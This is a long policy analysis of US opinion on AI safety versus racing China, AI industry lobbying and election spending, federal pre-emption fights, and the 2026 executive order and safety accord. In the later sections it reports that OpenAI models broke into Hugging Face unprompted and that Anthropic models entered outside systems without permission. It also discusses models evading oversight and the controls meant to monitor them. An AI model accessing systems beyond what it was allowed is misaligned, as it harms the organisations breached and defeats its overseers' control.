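A controlled test of whether mentioning China changes opinion would ask half of a sample about slowing AI development, and ask the other half the same question with a sentence about China added. Good experiments of this kind are hard to find. Most pollsters mention China or foreign competition to everyone, so their results show how many people choose safety after the mention, but not how many changed their minds because of it.

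In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% still said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans wanted such rules than opposed them.

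Swartz's comparison with an earlier survey suggests that talk of China may affect Republicans. In March 2025 the same company asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies "less competitive globally", and a majority in every party supported them. For the 2026 version, which named China, Swartz says only that more Republicans were in favor than opposed. The change of wording might explain the difference, but so might a year of Republican leaders arguing against regulation.

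The closest thing to a proper experiment is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a several-year-old study by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. GovAI told all participants that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior American security official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the good of all humanity. Participants then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI, and with cooperating with China even if America lost some advantages.

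The article about staying ahead of China changed little. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. This suggests that a message about the dangers of racing changes people's views more than a message about winning. But all participants, including those who got no article, had already read about an arms race, so the experiment could not compare mentioning China with not mentioning it. It also measured support for military investment, not for safety rules or a pause. Many participants supported both investment and cooperation, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

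Americans care about leading in AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that a smaller share, 43%, called American leadership extremely or very important. Swartz also found majority support for keeping the American lead and slowing China down. Most voters seem to want both safety and the lead, and to choose safety if they can have only one. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports similar results from a March poll, although a coalition of artists campaigning on AI paid for it.

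Pew's survey found that Americans are three times as likely to say China has the more advanced AI as to say the United States does, although American models are several months ahead in tests. Officials' warnings about losing the lead may not frighten people who think it is already lost, or may make them keener to catch up. The polls don't show which reaction is more common.

Talk of a race with China probably matters more in Washington than among voters. RAND found that older people, men and people more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important. Members of Congress are mostly older men, and those who write AI bills hear about the subject constantly. Unlike survey respondents, they would also take the blame if China pulled ahead. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll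 were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important, though slightly fewer than half of all adults said so.

### Whether the messenger matters

Researchers have hardly tested whether an insider persuades people more than an academic does. A good experiment would show everyone the same warning about AI and change only the name and job of the person giving it. The closest existing studies also vary other details.

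*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four passages to read. One was by Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee, and another was by Stuart Russell, a leading academic and textbook author. The third was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. The passages differ in argument and style as well as in author, so if Aschenbrenner's readers became more worried than Russell's, the reason might be his vivid description of the near future rather than his old job. AI experts are also an unusual audience, because they can judge the arguments for themselves.

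In GovAI's experiment, Musk and Hawking both warned of a catastrophic war, but only the warning from Musk, who runs technology companies, clearly changed people's answers. This is weak evidence that people believe a businessman's warnings about technology more than a scientist's. Hawking's article also appealed to common humanity, so the two warnings differed in more than who gave them. And finding a clear effect for one warning and an unclear effect for the other does not prove that the effects differ.

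Party labels have had slightly more attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans discount bad news about their own side. That is a test of whether people excuse their party's misconduct, and believing a researcher's warning is a different matter. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, went the other way and removed the labels. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against pre-emption, covered almost 6,200 Americans in a national sample and six selected states. They showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers:

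- Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60% agreement.
- Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people won 44%.
- Sacks' argument for cutting red tape won 35%, with 21% against.
- The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation won 32%, with 31% against.

These figures show which messages people like. Researchers could measure how much the messenger affects people's answers by repeating the survey with the messengers' names attached and comparing the responses of each party's supporters.

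Some supporters of regulation in Congress have avoided the question of whether to trust insiders by citing events. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Their letter also rejected testing led by the industry, so its argument can also persuade people who think the companies are raising false alarms for profit.

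### Why public support has not become law

A poll can group together people who would disagree over any actual bill. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast include supporters of a halt, a kill switch and compulsory testing, and some who want none of these. They also have different fears. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many want it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told them that job losses were his main concern. A politician can respond to that concern, or to the anger about data centres, without doing anything to keep AI under human control.

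Leaders also face little punishment for doing nothing. Most Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but *Trump and AI* found that only 18% of Republicans did, even though far more of them thought his priorities differed from their own. Party loyalty may matter most here, since Republican voters still want safety but loyalty seems to keep them from holding their own leaders responsible for it. Democratic leaders have a different reason to wait, because a bill passed in 2026 would need Trump's signature and give him some of the credit.

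Toscano and Stone tested whether a position on AI could win or lose votes. They told each person about one candidate, choosing at random the candidate's party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for data centres' power plants. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but Republicans in the six states disliked both. Toscano and Stone admit that people are poor judges of how they will vote, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions sound.

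None of the three positions concerned a slowdown or a model escaping control, so the experiment does not show whether voters would reward a candidate who acted on the insiders' warnings. More encouragingly for the insiders, 69% of voters in the same survey supported major fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% supported them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People seem willing to treat loss of control like any other harm when they hear about a particular accident and a company to blame. But the insiders mostly warn of a danger to everyone at an uncertain date, which is much harder to turn into a question that a candidate must answer.

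## What industry lobbying changes

AI companies pay hundreds of people to lobby the officials who would have to act on an insider's warning. This lobbying has clearly shaped the terms on which Congress might pass a safety law. There is much weaker evidence that it has changed officials' beliefs about the danger. The industry also did badly in the elections where it spent the most.

### Ways to weaken a warning without denying it

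At its simplest, lobbying buys access. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. In the same quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A researcher who resigns may hold Washington's attention for a week or two, while lobbyists are still available months later to help staff with details such as definitions.

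Companies and investors also have access to the administration through former colleagues who have joined it and through donations. Transformer points out that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Sam Altman personally.

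Campaign money adds a personal risk to an official's decision. A legislator may think a safety rule would do the country more good than harm and still vote against it, because supporting it could bring millions of dollars of attack ads.

Changes to a bill's wording can weaken a rule that nobody openly opposes. Many AI bills cover only companies above a certain revenue, or only accidents above a certain number of deaths. A lobbyist who gets one of those numbers changed can exempt a client without disputing the insiders' warnings.

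Promoting the race with China is the most efficient lobbying method, because the same argument works against every restriction. An official who accepts it will expect an audit, a testing rule or a slower pace to set the US back, even before reading the details.

### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including taxes and privacy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI.

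The companies whose staff issued the warnings spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for both. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, which brought its 2026 spending above its total for all of 2025.

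AI companies' lobbying spending rose again from July to September, the quarter when insiders' warnings were loudest. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO, a watchdog group, reports higher totals than other trackers, so its growth rates are more useful than its dollar figures. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

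Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying, and its lobbyists raised AI safety standards, among other subjects. The amount a company spends on lobbying shows how much it cares about Washington's decisions, but not which decisions it wants.

### How companies used China against regulation

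Tech executives were making this argument before the current AI boom. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer also reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

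Opponents of AI safety laws first made major use of the China argument in California in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it was too broad and might stifle innovation. The slogan about China may have helped to create opposition, but Newsom did not give it as a reason for his veto.

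OpenAI used the China argument most systematically in the comments it sent to the White House in March 2025, when the administration was preparing its AI action plan. The comments mention China more than 30 times, and the publication Transformer found references to it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government buy more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. It also argued that burdensome state laws would help China, and proposed relief from them for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The plan released in July did discourage state regulation.

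Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about protecting "America's competitive edge". The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". As early as 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had described this use of China as an argument against regulation.

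Companies that want stricter rules talk about China too. Amodei has argued for tighter controls on chip exports by warning that China could overtake the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, appeals to China do little to help officials choose between policies.

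Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has close links with Anthropic and has paid for much of the policy research on AI risk. But the quotations come from public documents, so readers can check them without trusting the outlet.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). They were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents.

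The table shows how much each network had spent on races by about July 2026. The figures for Leading the Future and Public First come from a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed, and those for Meta come from another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Network | Main backers | Spent by about July 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The founders of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | $24.7 million | Light rules set by a single federal law |
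| Meta's committees | Meta | $1.9 million | State politicians who share its views on AI |
| Public First | Anthropic and undisclosed donors | $20.8 million | Stronger safeguards |

Meta had put another $65 million into two committees that had spent nothing. Leading the Future claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three super PACs had declared only $75.8 million by July. One of its affiliates does not have to name its donors.

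Anthropic's part is also hard to trace. In February it announced $20 million for Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Even so, a gift that covers a nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

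Both networks spent cautiously in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to general election races that either party could win, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. By then, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

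A network that backs safe candidates will still have a high win rate. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### The race Alex Bores lost

The best test of what the money could buy was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. It spent about $8 million against him, which by Citation Needed's figures was nearly all it had spent on attacks by July.

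Bores warned that the attacks would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI. Groups that favour AI safety, including Public First, then supported him with $19 million, according to Rogelberg. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote.

Neither side got the result it paid for. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same rules. Bores's backers spent more than twice as much and lost. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Both sides' spending may not have decided the race, because Lasher was expected to win and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had given $10 million to support him.

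Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. As a signal, the result was ambiguous, because a legislator who writes a safety bill could expect opponents to spend heavily but supporters to spend even more. The attack also made Bores famous, and reporters quoted him on OpenAI's lobbying three months after he lost.

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of Congress were showing more willingness to regulate by mid-September, the opposite of what the threat should have produced if it had worked. But the threat may still have deterred some of them. Coxon's resignation and public anger about data centres could easily have outweighed its effect, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write out of fear.

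### Pre-emption as the price of a safety bill

The industry's most persistent demand in Washington has been pre-emption, a federal override of state AI laws. Companies have a legitimate complaint that different rules in California, New York and Illinois force them to satisfy the strictest or run separate compliance programmes. But Congress had passed no comparable safety law, so pre-emption alone would have removed the states' rules without replacing them.

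The first proposal, in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's laws on children's safety and musicians' rights. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after critics said that its exceptions were too weak, and proposed deleting the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis against.

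The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for deletion once his compromise had collapsed. Even so, the companies lost heavily despite having far more lobbyists than their opponents. Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to attach the override to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

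Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also told agencies to consider withholding some broadband money from states on the list. He justified the order partly by citing a race with adversaries. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he also told his advisers to draft a bill to override such laws.

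The House draft of June 2026, proposed by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, it would impose federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among the main duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), each developer would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan would have to cover models used only inside the company, including models that might evade oversight, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading developers would face audits twice a year.

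These duties address the insiders' main fear better than a release rule does, but the override covers the same area. States could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not add to the rules on how companies build it. If AI is improving as fast as the insiders say, that is a long time to rely on the first federal attempt.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replied that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign against pre-emption in Trahan's home state. Carson also leads Public First's committee for Democratic candidates, so Trahan, who had negotiated a safety bill, came under pressure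 from a network that Anthropic helps to fund.

Pre-emption became a condition of passing a safety bill because each side had something the other wanted. Republicans who would not otherwise pass safety rules might accept them to end the patchwork of state laws, and Democrats who had refused to give up those laws for nothing might do so in exchange for audits and fines. Each new state law makes a federal override more valuable to the companies, so supporters of regulation can demand better terms. Rogelberg writes that a slow Congress suits Leading the Future, but that is true only while the states are also slow to pass laws.

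The trade changes what a warning can achieve, without any lobbyist having to persuade anyone that the danger is a hoax. Even a member of Congress who believes the warning has to decide whether the draft's federal rules are worth three years without new state ones. House Democratic leaders rejected the draft within hours, and senators returned to the same bargain in the autumn.

### OpenAI and outside audits

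In September, Bores accused technology companies of lobbying against the rules they ask for in public. He cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, wants outside auditors to help enforce safety standards.

OpenAI replied, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said his preferred policy was "to have one". "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he added. The promise is welcome, but it doesn't answer the charge. A company reports an incident after something has gone wrong and largely decides what to disclose, while an auditor can find a problem the company has missed or would prefer to keep quiet.

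There are more charitable explanations than hypocrisy. OpenAI might want one federal audit and object to several state ones. Its lobbyists might have opposed badly written clauses rather than the principle. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, might also disagree with its lobbyists, since his job is to worry about alignment and theirs is to limit legal risk. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future took a position similar to the first explanation, telling the Associated Press that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Brockman's donations to the group are personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI's corporate policy is, but legislators will notice that he is the company's president.

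Lobbying over the federal draft could show which of these explanations is right. If OpenAI objects only to a patchwork of state laws, it should lobby for the twice-yearly audits in the House bill, and keep supporting them even if the override of state laws is removed. If its lobbyists accept the override but try to weaken the audits, Bores is right. The same test applies to Anthropic, whose critics suspect that it favours rules that would help its business. The strongest evidence against that suspicion would be Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

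### Telling lobbying apart from belief

Officials may adopt a policy that a company lobbied for without the lobbying having made any difference. Campaign Legal Center writes that the industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration brought clear "returns" in policy. But the Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, months before those gifts, so they could not have caused that promise. Earlier money may have mattered, since some investors had courted Trump before the platform came out and David Sacks held a fund-raiser for him in June.

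The effect also depends on how close a decision is. If lobbyists turn five senators against a bill that needs 60 votes, they change the outcome only if 60 to 64 senators would otherwise have supported it. With 70 supporters the bill would still pass, and with 50 it would have failed anyway. The same skill and spending can therefore decide one vote and have no effect on another, which is one reason the totals on disclosure forms are a poor measure of influence.

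Any influence from lobbying is easier to see when an industry's interest conflicts with officials' stated beliefs. The strongest case is probably the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China. The decision fits badly with talk of a decisive race, and Nvidia wanted it and had just increased its lobbying sevenfold. But Sacks had a theory that selling chips was the way to win. Showing that lobbying mattered would require evidence that officials adopted this theory after Nvidia pressed it on them, or that officials who had never met Nvidia rejected it.

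Most of the industry's successes are harder to attribute to lobbying because officials already agreed with the industry. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, and Trump later attacked those laws, but he had opposed regulation since his first day back in office. An unusual clause would be better evidence of influence, such as a revenue threshold or an exemption that no official had mentioned before a company suggested it. The 2025 votes on pre-empting state laws show the limits of influence more clearly, because the companies and Republican leaders wanted the same thing and still lost.

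The fight over audits in Massachusetts would be a good place to look for an effect of lobbying. Researchers could compare the bill's text before and after OpenAI's lobbyists met its sponsors, and ask the sponsors why they made each change. If a legislator had called outside audits essential, dropped them after those meetings and could point to no new evidence about safety or cost, lobbying would be the most likely explanation.

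## What Washington did after the warnings

The Trump administration took its first large step on dangerous AI models in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and the petition, resignation and essays of the following months. It was reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it off general sale. By early December the government had asked companies to let it test their models, forced two models off the market for several weeks, and collected voluntary safety promises, but it had not limited any American company's training.

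### The alarm over Mythos

Officials could fear Mythos without accepting any theory about alignment. Banks, hospitals and federal agencies all run software with undiscovered flaws, and an attacker with such a model could find them faster than the owners could repair them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, described Mythos as "a wakeup call" after reports that the White House might set up an AI working group by executive order. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, argued that no single company should be free to release a system that could undermine national security, and wanted impartial experts to lead the working group.

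The White House seemed ready to sign an executive order on AI in late May, and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Mythos had partly inspired the shelved draft, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical. If opponents of the order caused the delay, they gained very little from it.

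### What the June order asks for

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), concerns the government's own defences. It gave several agencies 30 days to begin strengthening protections for federal computer systems, and gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

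Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had those 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the companies. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify, and can lend the government a qualifying model for testing. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" who may use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

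The order's terms are easy on the companies. Access lasts "up to 30 days", so a company could comply by lending a model for a single day. The order does not say what officials may do if they dislike what they find. It adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This means only that officials cannot cite section 3 as the source of such a power, and it leaves every other law unchanged. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), read the wording too broadly when it told clients that the order prohibits such a requirement.

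The threshold measures only one danger, "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking. The choice of agencies fits this narrow purpose. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the lead, while the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main team for testing frontier models, only has to be consulted.

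The order leaves out cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The research model involved might well have qualified, but the order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and no such release was planned for that model. The instruction to prosecutors would not have helped much either, because the main federal computer-crime law generally punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

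Cameron describes the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, whereas Greenberg Traurig thinks it maintains the administration's permissive approach. They disagree mostly about what counts as a shift. Officials now wanted to examine models before customers got them, and they had put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models mattered. Examining models was not an entirely new idea, since the action plan of July 2025 had already called for CAISI, as the testing centre was then known, to examine frontier models with the companies. The order also gave officials no new power to stop a model they considered dangerous.

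### Export controls and the August framework

Officials soon showed that they could stop a release without new powers. In June, they kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks by imposing export controls over the guardrails on Fable 5. This was the government's most forceful action against an American AI developer over safety in 2026, but it had little to do with insiders' warnings about loss of control. Officials feared what people would do with the model, and they used a law meant to keep American technology from foreigners.

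In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes meetings on 3 and 4 August at which the White House reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, and the threshold for which models are covered remains classified. Goryachev also points out that someone at each company has to decide when to submit a model, a job that has no title yet. That person will probably face pressure not to delay a launch.

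The secrecy makes the framework hard to judge, because outsiders cannot tell which models qualified, whether the companies submitted them, or whether any test changed a release. There are good reasons to keep the tests classified, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass them and might teach attackers something.

The framework followed a timetable that officials had set eight weeks before the employees' petition appeared on 28 July. The 60 days in the June order ran out on Saturday 1 August, and the meetings began the following Monday. The close dates also make it easy to mistake the framework for a reply to the petition.

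### Why Congress did not act before the election

Congress was already discussing several bills when the September warnings came. The most promising Senate talks were between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They discussed imposing a legal duty of care on developers, with possible penalties for companies that failed to take reasonable precautions, and letting the government block dangerous models. The power to block models would have gone well beyond the June order, because officials could have used it against a product sold only to Americans.

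By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that both senators ruled out any committee action before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the text, and that a markup, when a committee amends and approves a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

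Pre-emption of state laws was probably one of the obstacles, because Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed it unless the federal standard was strong. A duty of care makes this dispute harder to settle, because courts and regulators decide case by case what it requires. Democrats would want to know what courts would require before they gave up the state laws, and companies would want assurance that 50 states could not each add their own version.

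Cruz also objected on 29 September to a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner that would create an AI Safety Board. His objection was enough to stop the bill, because the Senate only had time before the election to pass bills by unanimous consent. Cruz was a committee chair negotiating his own bill, so he had an obvious reason to keep Warner's from overtaking it. His objection is poor evidence that he disbelieved the insiders, since he had called AI's risks "dangerous and frightening" earlier that month.

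Two other bills did not become law before the election. Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu's bill would require a kill switch in powerful models, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's would make testing compulsory. Both had Republican and Democratic sponsors, and polls suggested that voters would support them. But Republican leaders decided when bills came to a vote, and none of them had promised to schedule one for either bill.

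### The accord of 29 September

Later that day Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a much weaker version of what Congress had failed to achieve. The accord fills one page, with the signatures on another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

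The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, both during training and after deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
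3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

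The first layer addresses the insiders' main fear better than the June order does. It applies during training, so it would cover a research model that never goes on sale, and unlike the June order, it mentions alignment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the kind of unintended way the text describes. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

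The accord does not require a company to stop if the controls fail. An auditor who found that OpenAI could no longer monitor a model's reasoning would report this to the board committee, which would arrange a remedy while training continued. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. Banks manage risk with a similar set of internal checks, auditors and board committees, but the law requires them to, and government supervisors can examine their books.

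Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the clause on outside audits a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. This is a good question because a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from a rule requiring accredited auditors. But financial auditing had the same weakness for decades, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

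That same afternoon, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions. Employees had noticed the danger and told their managers, but the warning went no further. Under the accord, the teams running the controls would also report to an independent board committee, so a warning that executives dismissed could still reach the board. However, Aschenbrenner took his concerns to board members and says this contributed to OpenAI's decision to fire him. The four layers do not protect employees who do the same.

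Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It might have a little unintended legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and a public promise to hire an outside auditor could mislead customers if the company never hired one. Most of the accord's promises are so general that they would be hard to enforce this way. Some companies, including Amazon, did not sign the accord and so made none of these promises.

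Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, the industry's most prominent critic of the speed of AI development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It resembles the first step of his plan because it brings in outsiders to check each company, but he wanted them to have an employee's access, and under the accord they would only assess the controls. The accord contains nothing like his second step, an agreed limit on the rate of progress.

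Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name an official to lead AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would sit on the board. A board that a president creates alone is easy to abolish, as Biden's reporting rules were. Warner's board would have been created by statute, so a later president could not have abolished it without Congress.

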